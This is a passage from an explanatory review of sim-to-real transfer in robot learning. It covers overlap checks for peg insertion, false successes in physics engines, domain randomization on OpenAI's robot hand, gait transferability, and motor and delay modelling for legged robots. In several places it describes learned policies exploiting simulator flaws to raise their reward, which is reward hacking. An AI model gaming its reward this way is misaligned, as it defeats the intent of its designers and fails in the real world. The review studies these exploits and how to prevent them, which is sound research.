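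The third method was a curriculum, which starts with easier versions of the task. Normally the peg would begin partly inserted and start higher as the policy improved. Policies trained this way failed when the peg began above the hole, probably because they had adapted too closely to pegs that were already in it. Tang and colleagues instead chose each starting height at random between a lower limit and a fixed point 10 millimetres above the hole. The lower limit began 10 millimetres below the top of the hole, rose by 5 millimetres whenever more than 80% of attempts succeeded, and fell by 3 millimetres whenever fewer than 10% did.

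To test each method, they replaced it while keeping the other two and ran 5,000 simulated peg insertions per version.

| Version | Full insertion | At least partial insertion |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 88.6% | 96.6% |
| No overlap check | below 40% | – |
| Overlap check with the cut-off only | below 40% | – |
| Overlap check with the weight only | below 40% | – |
| Reward from four points on one axis | 15.4% | 64.4% |
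| Reward from thirteen points on three axes | 54.2% | 83.8% |
| Reward from distances between mesh corners | 1.8% | 47.8% |
| No curriculum | 66.8% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary curriculum | 32.4% | 46.0% |

For the overlap check, successes were also counted in several ways, from all insertions to only those with less than 0.5 millimetres of overlap. The success rate with the full check was between 84.9% and 87.6% under every count, so its successes rarely depended on deep overlap.

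The other versions scored below 40% even when every insertion counted. A learner that had found a reliable way through the socket wall would have scored high under this lenient count, so the simulator's errors seem to have disrupted learning more than they produced a successful trick. The cheetah's learner, by contrast, found a flaw that consistently raised its reward. The experiment doesn't show why the cut-off and the weight worked only in combination.

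### What happened on the real robot

In the real trials, a person first guided the arm until the part was in its socket, and the software recorded that position as the target. The policy then started from a random position and received the target with an error of up to 2 millimetres in each horizontal direction. In a second experiment, the robot also had to find the parts with a camera, pick them up and carry them to their sockets.

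| Parts | Simulated insertion | Real insertion | Real pick, carry and insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pegs | 88.6% | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Gears | 82.0% | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Two electrical plugs | – | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | – | 100 of 120 | 107 of 120 |

The robot used its peg policy to insert electrical plugs, which were new to it. It succeeded more often in reality than in simulation with gears, but less often with pegs. Conditions in the two settings differed somewhat, so these results don't measure the performance gap exactly.

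None of the three training methods was tested on a real robot both with and without it. Tang and colleagues did make that comparison for a fourth method, which they applied only when running the policy. The policy's actions are small changes in position, and the usual controller sets its target by adding each change to the arm's current position. If friction holds the arm still, the target stays the same small distance away and the arm remains stuck. For example, if the controller pushes with 1 newton for each millimetre between the arm and its target, and friction resists with 3 newtons, actions of 1 millimetre never move the arm. The new method adds each change to the previous target instead, so after a few steps the target is more than 3 millimetres away and the arm moves.

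In real trials with three goals and 20 attempts at each, this method left an error of about 2 millimetres, much less than the usual controller did. The robot manufacturer's own controller, without any learned policy, left an error of 4.45 millimetres. These trials support the method and show that the system works as a whole, but they don't show that the overlap check improved transfer. The simulated results still make the check a reasonable precaution.

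### Errors that nobody measures

Of the 120 insertion attempts, ten never got the part into its socket, almost always because it slipped in the gripper, and another ten stopped partway, almost always because the part wedged against the sides. Both faults involve friction, which the overlap check doesn't examine. The check also compares the part only with its socket, so it would miss a simulated finger that sank into the part and held it more firmly than a real finger could. Tang and colleagues recommend simulating friction more accurately and adding touch sensors to the gripper.

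Discounting reduces an episode's influence on the learner only if the software detects an error in it. *Imitating What Works* (2026) used simulation to assess policies learned from videos of people. In the stirring task, the simulator ignored collisions with the pot, which caused a large portion of the failures on the real robot. An overlap check would miss this error if it covered only the objects that the simulator allows to collide.

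*ConCent* (2026) records one real demonstration, adjusts the simulator's local contact behaviour to match it, and constrains the policy to contact of that kind, rather than listing contacts that the learner should distrust. Policies without the constraint did not transfer reliably on tasks that included insertion. The constraint can protect against simulator errors that nobody has identified, since the policy stays near contact that occurred in reality. But it probably also rules out sound techniques that the demonstration doesn't contain.

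Insertion policies trained only in simulation have since improved. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports real insertions with clearances as small as 0.02 millimetres, about a twenty-fifth of the clearance in *IndustReal*. Its policies respond to measured forces, which Tang and colleagues had deliberately not used. One policy, trained on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real tasks it had not trained on.

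### Counting false successes

Like the video models, physics engines produce false successes, episodes that count as successes in simulation but fail in reality. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) instead uses the term for episodes in which a robot's own sensors indicate success although the task has failed, an error that can occur even when the simulated physics is perfect.

The most direct way to find false successes in simulation is to repeat them on a real robot. *DEXTERA* (2026), which builds simulated tasks from a single image, replayed the commands from 30 successful simulated runs per task on a physical robot. Of 390 replays, 343 worked, so about 12% of the simulated successes were false. On one task all 30 replays worked, but a policy's high success rate in simulation did not carry over to the real robot. A replay tests the physics along one recorded path, whereas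 a policy also has to interpret real camera images and recover when it leaves the path.

A few grasps that succeed in simulation can account for most failures on the real robot. In *ArtManip* (2026), a robot hand opened and closed objects with moving parts, and 257 of 300 real attempts completed at least one cycle. Seven grasps failed in all five of their trials, accounting for 35 of the 43 failures. All seven held the object mostly near the edge of a fingertip pad, where a small shift breaks the contact. The simulated objects were made of boxes and lacked the curves and uneven thickness of the real ones, which helps explain why the best grasps in simulation weren't always the best on the robot.

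*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* took the commands from 320 real attempts to pack a toy and replayed them in simulation. Failing in reality but succeeding in simulation was more common than the reverse, which the paper attributes to simplified contact or friction.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* looked for false successes without a physical robot. Besides the placed objects that PhysX threw out, it found 19 successful episodes that contained an ejection. Most involved the can and basket, where the can may fly out and land back inside. When the researchers replayed these episodes with a limit on how fast the engine could separate the objects, 10 of the 19 failed. In another benchmark, they used a simple rule to flag episodes in which an object kept moving with a gripper after it opened, which picked out 179 of 4,800.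 They watched 20 of these, and in 10 the object was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. In one, a drill hung from a single finger beyond the edge of the table.

Some published success rates openly include episodes in which objects pass through each other. Abuelsamen examined a simulated handover between two robot hands with a reported success rate of 94%, which includes cases where the engine failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. NVIDIA's published code for assembly tasks reduces the reward as overlap approaches a millimetre, but among 21 methods for turning an object within a robot hand, Abuelsamen found none that includes overlap in the policy's reward. Researchers sometimes measure overlap in the poses they give a policy to copy, but Abuelsamen found no reported measurement of the overlap a learned policy produced in the simulator where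 it ran.

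## A robot hand trained in randomized simulators

Tang and colleagues' overlap check protects against one simulator error that they knew about in advance. Domain randomization can also protect against errors nobody has identified. It trains a policy in many randomly varied versions of the simulator, so a trick that works in only a few of them earns little reward on average.

### How much noise a simulator needs

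The method grew out of work on small wheeled robots in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to evolve the robots' controllers, but a typical evolutionary run scores candidates hundreds of thousands of times, according to *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997). At a minute per trial, 200,000 trials on a real robot would take more than four months nonstop.

*Noise and the reality gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) investigated whether a simulator could replace a real robot if it treated noise properly. Jakobi and colleagues modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, and set the model's parameters from measurements.

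Noise here means random error that the simulator adds to sensor readings and movements. Without noise, a simulated infrared sensor gives exactly the same reading every time the robot is 3 centimetres from a wall, and a controller could evolve to turn at that reading. A real sensor's readings vary even at the same distance. Too much noise could also mislead the search, because a controller might come to depend on random jolts to get the robot out of corners.

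With suitable noise, the evolved controllers behaved almost the same on the real robot as in simulation. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports that several studies confirmed the intuition that simulated conditions should match real ones as closely as possible.

Jakobi later set out general conditions under which an evolved controller should transfer. According to Muratore and colleagues, the early methods aimed to keep the learner from focusing on small details of the simulation. The same reasoning applies to any feature a simulator gets wrong. If the feature changes from one trial to the next, a controller that depends on one version of it will often fail and score badly.

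### Averaging over simulators

Modern domain randomization varies physical quantities such as friction, mass and delay as well as sensor noise. Training looks for the policy weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], averaged over settings ξ drawn from p

As in the formula for the simulation optimization bias, ξ denotes the simulator's settings and J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected return under them. The designer chooses p, the probability distribution of those settings. The software usually draws a new ξ at the start of each episode, and the learning algorithm is otherwise unchanged.

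Suppose an honest gait earns 30 in every simulator. An exploit works only when friction is unusually low, so it earns 100 in one simulator in ten and −20 in the rest, where the robot falls. Its average is

0.1 · 100 + 0.9 · (−20) = 10 − 18 = −8

and training prefers the honest gait. If the engineer had used a single simulator with that low friction, training would have chosen the exploit. The exploit would also win if it worked in more than about 42% of the simulators, so the range has to extend well beyond the conditions that the exploit needs.

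Suppose another exploit relies on the engine's contact code, which pushes a foot out of the floor too hard whatever the friction. It earns 100 in every draw, so its average beats the honest gait's. Drawing more simulators doesn't help, because they all share the error, just as every layout of the hide-and-seek game shared the rule that let agents ride boxes.

Randomization also makes policies more cautious even when they aren't exploiting the simulator. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person strapped into a spring catapult who wants to fly as low as possible but doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The person can choose only how far to stretch the spring, and the harmless setting differs between the planets.

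Suppose the two planets are equally likely, the springs have the same stiffness, and the harmless setting is 0 centimetres on Mars and 10 on Venus. The height of the flight grows with the square of the distance from the harmless setting and shrinks as gravity increases. Gravity is 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars and 8.9 on Venus, so a setting of about 2.9 centimetres gives the lowest average height. That setting throws the passenger upwards on both planets, whereas a passenger who knew the planet could choose the harmless setting and stay seated.

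### Turning a block in the hand

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker et al., 2018) applied the method to a machine that is much harder to control, the Shadow Dexterous Hand. It has five fingers and 24 joints, which motors move through tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to within 23 degrees of a target orientation, and then received a new target. The policy received a reward for reducing the angle to the target, a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

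The researchers built a MuJoCo model of the hand and calibrated it by adjusting 264 values until the simulated fingers moved like the real ones in a recording a few minutes long. The model was still a rough approximation, because it turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons and treated all surfaces as rigid, although real fingertips deform. The researchers therefore varied the physics around the calibrated values during training.

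| Quantity | Range, relative to the calibrated value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Friction between surfaces | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

They also changed gravity slightly and added effects that MuJoCo did not model. In each episode, about half of the motors responded 80 milliseconds late. Simulated play in the tendons absorbed small movements, fingertip markers disappeared for a second at a time, and random forces pushed the block. For the version that located the block with cameras, they varied colours, lighting and camera positions.

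The hand's touch sensors were too difficult to randomize convincingly because they respond to air pressure and temperature as well as contact, so the researchers did not give the policy their readings. This kept the policy from exploiting the simulated sensors, but it also kept it from benefiting from the real ones.

Randomizing weight and friction over these ranges can make a policy cautious. The grip needed to hold a block between two fingers is proportional to the block's weight divided by the friction coefficient. The heaviest, most slippery block in these ranges needs 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1, times the calibrated grip. A policy that can't tell which block it is holding has to squeeze that hard every time or drop some blocks.

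Learning in varied simulators also takes longer. Without randomization, the policy learned to turn the block after about 3 years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half of computing. To perform equally well in the fully randomized simulators, it needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of computing.

### What the real hand showed in 2018

The researchers trained five policies, four of them with some or all of the randomization left out, and ran each ten times on the real hand. They counted successes until the hand dropped the block, got stuck on one target for 80 seconds or completed 50 rotations.

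| Left out of training | Mean successes | Median successes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Variation in physical quantities | 3.5 | 2 |
| Delays, play in the tendons and other added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | 1.1 | 0 |

The differences are convincing despite the small number of trials. Only one trial in ten exceeded two successes without randomization, compared with nine for the fully randomized policy. Randomization did not close the gap between simulation and reality, however, because the fully randomized policy usually reached the maximum of 50 successes in simulation.

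It is less clear whether randomization prevented exploits. Andrychowicz and colleagues do not report any policy using a trick comparable to the navigation robots' sliding. Leaving out the added effects, such as motor delay, was as harmful as leaving out the variation in physical quantities. This suggests that many policies dropped the real block because they had not been trained with those effects, rather than because they had learned to exploit the simulator.

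The trials also exposed problems that the simulator did not include. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked. The hand dropped the block most often while tilting its wrist down, and the wrist joint also broke more often than any other part. When the researchers locked that joint and continued training, the average number of successes rose from 18.8 to 26.4.

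The hand managed only a few rotations of a ball before failing. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this was because they had not randomized MuJoCo's settings for rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details such as screw holes in the hand. If the first explanation is right, the policy was robust only to the kinds of variation that the designers had included.

### Letting the ranges widen

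*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the team put the 2018 block policy back on the hand a year later, it averaged 4.0 successes instead of 18.8. The team presumes that changes made to the hand in the meantime, such as extending the rubber on its fingertips, caused the drop. They also trained a new policy with the 2018 randomization ranges in an updated simulator. It averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the hand.

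The 2018 ranges worked because people had spent months tuning them, trying policies on the hand and adjusting the simulator in response. The policy never trained on data from the hand, so the transfer was zero-shot in the usual sense, even though the tuning relied on those trials.

The team automated this tuning with a procedure called automatic domain randomization. Each setting has a lower and an upper limit that both start at the calibrated value, so training begins in a single simulator.

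1. In about half of the episodes, the software picks one setting, such as the size of the block, and fixes it at one of its two limits. It draws the other settings at random from their current ranges.
2. It records how many targets the policy reaches in that episode.
3. After 240 results for the same limit, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the limit outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inwards.
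4. The policy trains on all the episodes, including those that test a limit.

The ranges therefore widen as the policy improves. Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the d ranges as

breadth = (1/d) Σᵢ log( upper limitᵢ − lower limitᵢ )

An increase of 0.7 means the typical range has doubled in width. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The idea was that a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every one of such varied simulators, so it has to learn to adapt.

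This seems to conflict with the 1990s advice to match real conditions closely. But a policy with memory can discover a friction value that stays fixed for an episode, whereas sensor noise that changes at every moment only obscures what the robot observes. OpenAI's team also found it important to centre the ranges on realistic values.

The results on the block are the clearest comparison. The simulated score is the average of 500 trials, the real one of ten.

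| Block policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as reported in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The third and fourth policies each trained for about 14 days and differed only in their randomization ranges. The third scored slightly higher in simulation but far lower on the real hand. The simulated test used the 2018 ranges, which the third policy had trained on, so it favoured that policy.

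Widening the randomization ranges gradually worked better than starting with wide ones. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, the policies took longest to learn with the widest ranges. The team expects that sufficiently wide ranges would prevent learning altogether, because the policy would succeed too rarely to receive a useful reward.

### The Rubik's cube

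The main difficulty in solving a Rubik's cube with one hand is handling the cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy had to flip the cube and turn its top face without dropping it. The researchers modelled the cube as 26 rigid pieces. Real plastic deforms slightly, so a face can turn even when its neighbours are a little misaligned. MuJoCo allows small overlaps between rigid pieces, which had a similar effect. These soft contacts produce false results in simulations of tight assembly, but they made this simulation more realistic.

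In an early model of the cube, the perfectly cubic pieces jammed too easily, so the researchers bevelled their edges. They calibrated the cube's physics only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

They tested each policy ten times on a fixed scramble of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the cube, 43 moves in total. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up correctly.

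| Cube policy | Mean successful moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first three rows used a cube with built-in sensors that reported how far each face had turned. The full scramble is close to the hardest case, since almost every cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. The best policy failed eight times out of ten on the full scramble, so randomization made transfer possible on a very complex task but did not make it reliable.

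The policies trained on the 2018 ranges could cope with a breadth of at most −0.569, compared with 0.479 for the best cube policy. That difference corresponds to ranges about 2.9 times as wide. But the best policy also trained for much longer, with four times the computing power, and the team changed its network and simulator along the way. The two-week policies are a fairer test of the ranges alone, and they differed little on the cube.

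The network that located the cube in camera images also depended on randomization, which raised its average orientation error from 4 to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but cut it from 129 to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

### What people still had to choose

Automatic randomization decides how wide each range should be, but people decide which settings to vary. Akkaya and colleagues point out that it cannot vary an effect that the simulator doesn't model. To compensate, they added disturbances from neural networks with random weights, which they replaced in every episode:

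action = (1 − α) · policy's action + α · random network's action

The procedure set the strength α the same way as the other ranges. Other random networks pushed on the pieces of the cube. In tests between simulators, random networks worked better than an opponent trained to find the most harmful disturbances, perhaps because they produce more varied ones. Such pushes can imitate many kinds of missing physics without anyone having to identify them, but they can't reproduce a screw hole that catches the block at one spot.

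For the cube, the team also varied settings that affect exploits, including the softness of MuJoCo's contacts and its time step. In 2018, they had lengthened each 8-millisecond step by less than a millisecond on average. The energy that Cheney's soft robots gained from undetected overlap rises with the square of the step, so the 2018 variation would have changed that gain by about a fifth at most. By 2019, the simulated time per action ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 seconds, which would change the gain nearly sevenfold if the engine still took ten steps per action.

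Such variation would defeat a policy that relied on one precise rebound, but not one that could exploit any rebound. The widening procedure doesn't protect against the second kind, because it measures the policy by its successes in simulation. An exploit that worked in every simulator would increase those successes and cause the procedure to widen the ranges.

Better modelling of the robot also helped. In the original simulator, the two outer joints of each finger always bent by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand the inner one bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and recalibrated the joints. In ten trials each with a simplified cube, a policy trained in the corrected simulator averaged 14.3 successful turns, compared with 4.8 for one trained in the original. Measuring a robot and adjusting the simulator to match is called system identification, and some humanoid teams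 now say they prefer it to wide randomization.

The team had to compare recordings of the real and simulated fingers to find that error, because a dropped cube looks much the same whether the cause is a badly modelled joint, a worn tendon or a screw hole. It also built a system to detect broken tendons during trials, partly to distinguish hardware faults from bad policies.

### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

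A policy with memory can avoid some of the caution that randomization causes. It can test a block's weight in the first few seconds and adjust its grip. On the real hand in 2018, OpenAI's policy averaged 18.8 successes with memory and 4.7 without it.

Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials to examine how the policy's memory works. The policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the memory mid-trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. They also trained a small separate network to guess the simulator's settings from the memory alone. At the start of an episode it did no better than chance, but within seconds it could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. It did much worse on the cube's mass, which matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

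This is a limited form of the self-correction that the argument about advanced AI predicts. The policy starts with a wrong assumption about its surroundings, its actions have unexpected effects, and it adjusts without human help. But it learned to do this over thousands of years of simulated practice, in which people chose what varied. It also adjusted to some changes less well than to others. When a joint broke partway through a trial, the policy improved afterwards but never performed as well as one that had started with the joint broken.

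Other researchers give the policy an explicit estimate of the simulator's settings, called the context. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained two networks together. The estimator receives a set of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and summarizes them as a vector ĉ. The policy chooses its action from the current state and ĉ. They compared three ways of training the estimator:

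- It predicts the simulator's true settings c, such as mass and friction, and training minimizes the squared error ‖ĉ − c‖².
- It produces any summary that helps another network predict the next state. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction.
- It produces any summary that improves the policy's own training objective.

The true settings are available only in simulation, so the first method needs a simulator for training. On the real robot, the estimator uses observed transitions in all three cases.

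The researchers tested the policies on a standard simulated control task and on a real Franka Panda arm that pushed a box to a target location. With the same amount of training experience, ordinary domain randomization transferred worst, and the policies that received a context did better in every setting. The best way to train the estimator differed between tasks.

The ordinary policy in this comparison saw only the current state and had no memory, so it could not have inferred the box's friction. The result shows that inferring the dynamics is better than ignoring them, as OpenAI's test without memory also suggested, but it doesn't show whether an explicit estimate is better than a general-purpose memory.

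Letting a policy infer which simulator it is in can also weaken the protection against exploits. In the earlier example, the exploit works in one simulator in ten and averages −8, so a policy that must behave the same way everywhere avoids it. A policy that recognizes its simulator can use the exploit where it works and the normal gait elsewhere, which averages 0.1 · 100 + 0.9 · 30 = 37. The normal gait alone averages 30, so training would now keep the exploit. On a real robot, the policy would walk normally as long as its estimate was right, but it would fall if it mistook the real floor for the simulator in which the exploit works.

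## Walking robots and simulators corrected by measurement

Domain randomization trains a policy to tolerate the simulator's errors rather than correcting them. Researchers can also run the real robot, measure how its movements differ from the simulated ones, and use the differences to improve training. Much of this work involves legged robots, which can fall over if the simulator is wrong about their motors or their grip on the ground.

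### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, experimented with a small four-legged robot that had eight motors. Two numbers defined its gait. One controlled the posture around which the legs swung, and the other controlled how far they swung. The score was the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds.

Over ten runs, the best gaits that an evolutionary algorithm found in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the robot. Because the gaits varied by only two numbers, the researchers could map nearly all of them, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one had only one important peak, and the robot performed very badly at one of the simulated peaks. Some gaits, in a region shared by both maps, covered more than 900 millimetres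 both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

Mouret and colleagues blame the mismatch mainly on slipping feet, which the simulator modelled poorly, and on unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly. Their remedy, the transferability approach, learns to predict where the simulator is wrong instead of correcting it.

1. An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of 40 gaits in simulation for 200 generations.
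2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. This takes about ten real trials in total.
3. Motion-capture cameras record the robot's path, and software measures how far it departs from the simulated path.
4. From these few results, the software predicts the mismatch for every untested gait. It compares gaits by their simulated distance, average body height and final heading.
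5. The algorithm favours gaits that have both a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch. At the end, the researchers take the gait that travels furthest in simulation among those whose predicted mismatch is acceptable.

The prediction is a weighted average in which similar gaits count for more. In its common form,

predicted mismatch = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (distance to tested gait i)²

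where mᵢ is the mismatch measured for gait i. Suppose one tested gait lies at a distance of 1 from a new gait and had a mismatch of 10 centimetres, and another lies at a distance of 3 and had a mismatch of 100. The weights are 1 and 1/9, and the predicted mismatch is 19 centimetres.

This can rule out similar exploits without anyone diagnosing the error behind them. Mouret and colleagues mention simulated robots that bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, much like Cheney's soft robots. Once one such behavior has failed on the real robot, the software predicts a large mismatch for others with a similar body height. The method would miss an exploit that has the same three measurements as a sound gait.

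According to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), the approach produced a gait that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 on the robot. That was about 10 centimetres less in simulation, but nearly 70 centimetres more on the robot, than the best gait found in simulation. The approach also beat evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials, and adjusting the best simulated gait on the robot in ten small steps. It found a good gait but not the best possible one, which covered about 1.5 metres both in simulation and on the robot.

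Real trials correct the search more directly here than in the earlier cases, because their results change which gaits the algorithm selects. People still chose the three measurements and decided how much mismatch to accept.

### The Minitaur's motors and delays

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. The reward was the distance it ran minus a small penalty for energy use. In the physics engine Bullet with its default settings, the policy learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately.

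The researchers took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured its pieces, and corrected the simulated body. They then replaced Bullet's motor model. By default, Bullet picks whatever motor force will satisfy the control rule at the end of the time step. A real controller can react only to the joint's current angle and speed, so strong settings that are stable in simulation can make a real motor oscillate. The new model used the standard equations for an electric motor:

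torque = K · I

I = (V − K · speed) / R

I is the current, V the applied voltage, R the electrical resistance and K a constant from the motor's specification. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the applied one, so it has less torque available at high speed.

The real robot now often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet, although the same controller worked in simulation. This happened because the first equation holds only for an ideal motor. A real motor's torque levels off as the current rises, so the researchers replaced the straight line with a measured curve.

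The other major error was delay. Bullet reports the robot's state instantly, but real readings arrive late. Suppose a controller corrects a tilt x with a push of strength k, using a reading that is T seconds old. For short delays, the push is approximately

−k · x(t − T) ≈ −k · x(t) + k · T · v(t)

where v is the speed at which the tilt is changing. The second term pushes in the direction the robot is already moving, so it adds energy to every wobble. If friction and damping don't remove that energy, the wobble grows until the robot falls. A simulator without delay omits the term and makes the controller look more stable than it is.

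Tan and colleagues measured the delay by sending a motor a brief pulse and timing how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the chip that controlled the motors and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy. They then delayed the policy's sensor readings in simulation by the same amount.

In the corrected simulator, the policy learned to gallop at 1.34 metres per second. On the robot it ran at 1.18, nearly as fast as the manufacturer's hand-designed gallop, and used 35% less power. The earlier slow walk disappeared after the correction, but it was not an exploit. The default motor model was probably too heavily damped, which prevented faster gaits from earning more reward.

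Tan and colleagues also tested how much the corrections mattered, using a slower trotting gait. They trained 100 policies for each version of the simulator and ran the three with the highest simulated scores on the robot, three times each. Choosing policies this way makes the test demanding because of the simulation optimization bias. With the default simulator, the policies performed well in simulation and poorly on the robot. Random pushes during training did not fix this alone, but policies trained with them in the corrected simulator performed similarly in simulation and on the robot. Without either the motor model or the delay, the policies did not work on the robot.

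Giving a policy less information also helped it work on the real robot. Policies that received the motor angles as well as the body's tilt scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. The researchers suggest that with more inputs, the robot's sensor readings were less likely to resemble those in training.

### A motor model learned from four minutes of data

The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so a few equations describe them well. ANYmal, a 32-kilogram four-legged robot, has 12 motors that each drive a joint through gears and a spring, with several layers of control software in between. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues compared three ways to simulate these motors.

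The first model assumed ideal motors that deliver any torque instantly. The second used the motors' real control code and measured physical values, which the researchers adjusted by hand for more than a week. With either model, the real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a single step. Hwangbo and colleagues think inaccurate delays probably caused this.

A delay of 2 milliseconds is enough to cancel the damping in ANYmal's joint controller. The controller applies 50 newton-metres of torque per radian of position error and 0.1 newton-metres of damping per radian per second of joint speed. The delay adds negative damping of 50 · 0.002 = 0.1 in the same units, which leaves only friction to stop the joint from shaking.

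The third method replaced the equations with a small neural network:

1. The researchers made ANYmal move its feet up and down in waves of 5 to 10 centimetres at 1 to 25 cycles per second, and pushed the robot by hand while it moved.
2. Sensors recorded each joint's position error, speed and torque 400 times a second. Since there were 12 motors, less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million samples.
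3. A network learned to predict the torque from the position error and speed at the current moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier.
4. During training, the network supplied the torque for each simulated joint, and an ordinary physics engine calculated the motion of the body and its contact with the ground.

| Motor model | Average error on held-out recordings | Average error while trained policies ran |
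|---|---|---|
| Ideal motors | 3.55 newton-metres | 5.74 newton-metres |
| Neural network | 0.74 newton-metres | 0.97 newton-metres |

The network's error was about 30% higher on the policies' own movements than on the held-out recordings. Even so, ANYmal's policies had less room to exploit such errors than the walking policies trained entirely inside neural networks, because the network modeled only the motors. The recordings also needed to include a wide range of movements, because when they covered too few frequencies, the simulated robot began to oscillate unnaturally during training.

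The resulting policy ran at 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, whose previous record was 1.2. A second policy learned to get up after a fall and succeeded from all nine positions in which the researchers placed the robot. Training it required realistic fallen poses, but poses chosen at random often had overlapping body parts, which made the simulated motion unrealistic. The researchers therefore dropped the simulated robot from 1 metre and started each attempt from the pose in which it landed.

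These results also depended on some randomization. The researchers expected errors of up to about 20% in their estimates of the robot's masses and inertias, so they trained the policy on 30 slightly different simulated bodies. This covered the uncertainty that remained after measurement had corrected the largest error.

### Penalties that engineers write into the reward

A policy trained only to move at the right speed may still shake its legs or drag its feet. Engineers discourage this with penalties in the reward. Aljalbout and colleagues say it is common to penalise large actions and abrupt changes between consecutive actions. The table lists some of the penalties used to train ANYmal. Hwangbo and colleagues explain only a few of them, so the last column also draws on failures in other projects.

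| Penalty | What the software measures | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky commands | Squared change in torque from one step to the next | Fast shaking that the motor model predicts badly, and exploits like the twitching of Sims's swimmers |
| High torque | Squared torque | Wasted energy and overheated motors |
| Slipping feet | Sideways speed of a foot while it touches the ground | Gaits that depend on inaccurate simulated friction |
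| Low feet | Height of a moving foot below 7 centimetres | Tripping over bumps that the flat simulated floor lacks |
| Hard knocks, when getting up | Impact on parts other than the feet | Broken components |

Some of these penalties guard against exploits, and others against damage that the simulator doesn't model, such as overheated motors and cracked casings. The policy can't learn to avoid this damage from the simulation alone, so an engineer who knows about it has to add a penalty.

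The engineer also has to decide how much weight to give each reward term. In ANYmal's walking task, the robot earns at most 2.5 points per second for following the commanded speed. The torque penalty is 0.005 times the squared torque, so the robot loses 8 points per second for a single motor at its maximum of 40 newton-metres. Engineers can't get the right ratio from a measurement. If the penalty is too low, the robot moves unnaturally, and if it is too high, the robot learns to stand still. The researchers therefore began training with all such penalties at 30% of their final strength, which reduced the penalty for that motor to 2.4 points per second, and raised them gradually. Designing and tuning the walking reward took about two days. The reward for getting up took about a week, mainly because it was hard to express safety concerns as penalties.

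Hwangbo and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty for speed errors can make falling over the best strategy early in training. Suppose a robot loses 3 points per second for walking clumsily through a 6-second episode, and 1 point for a fall, which ends the episode. It then loses 18 points by walking but only 1 by falling at once. The researchers solved this by capping the penalty for speed errors.

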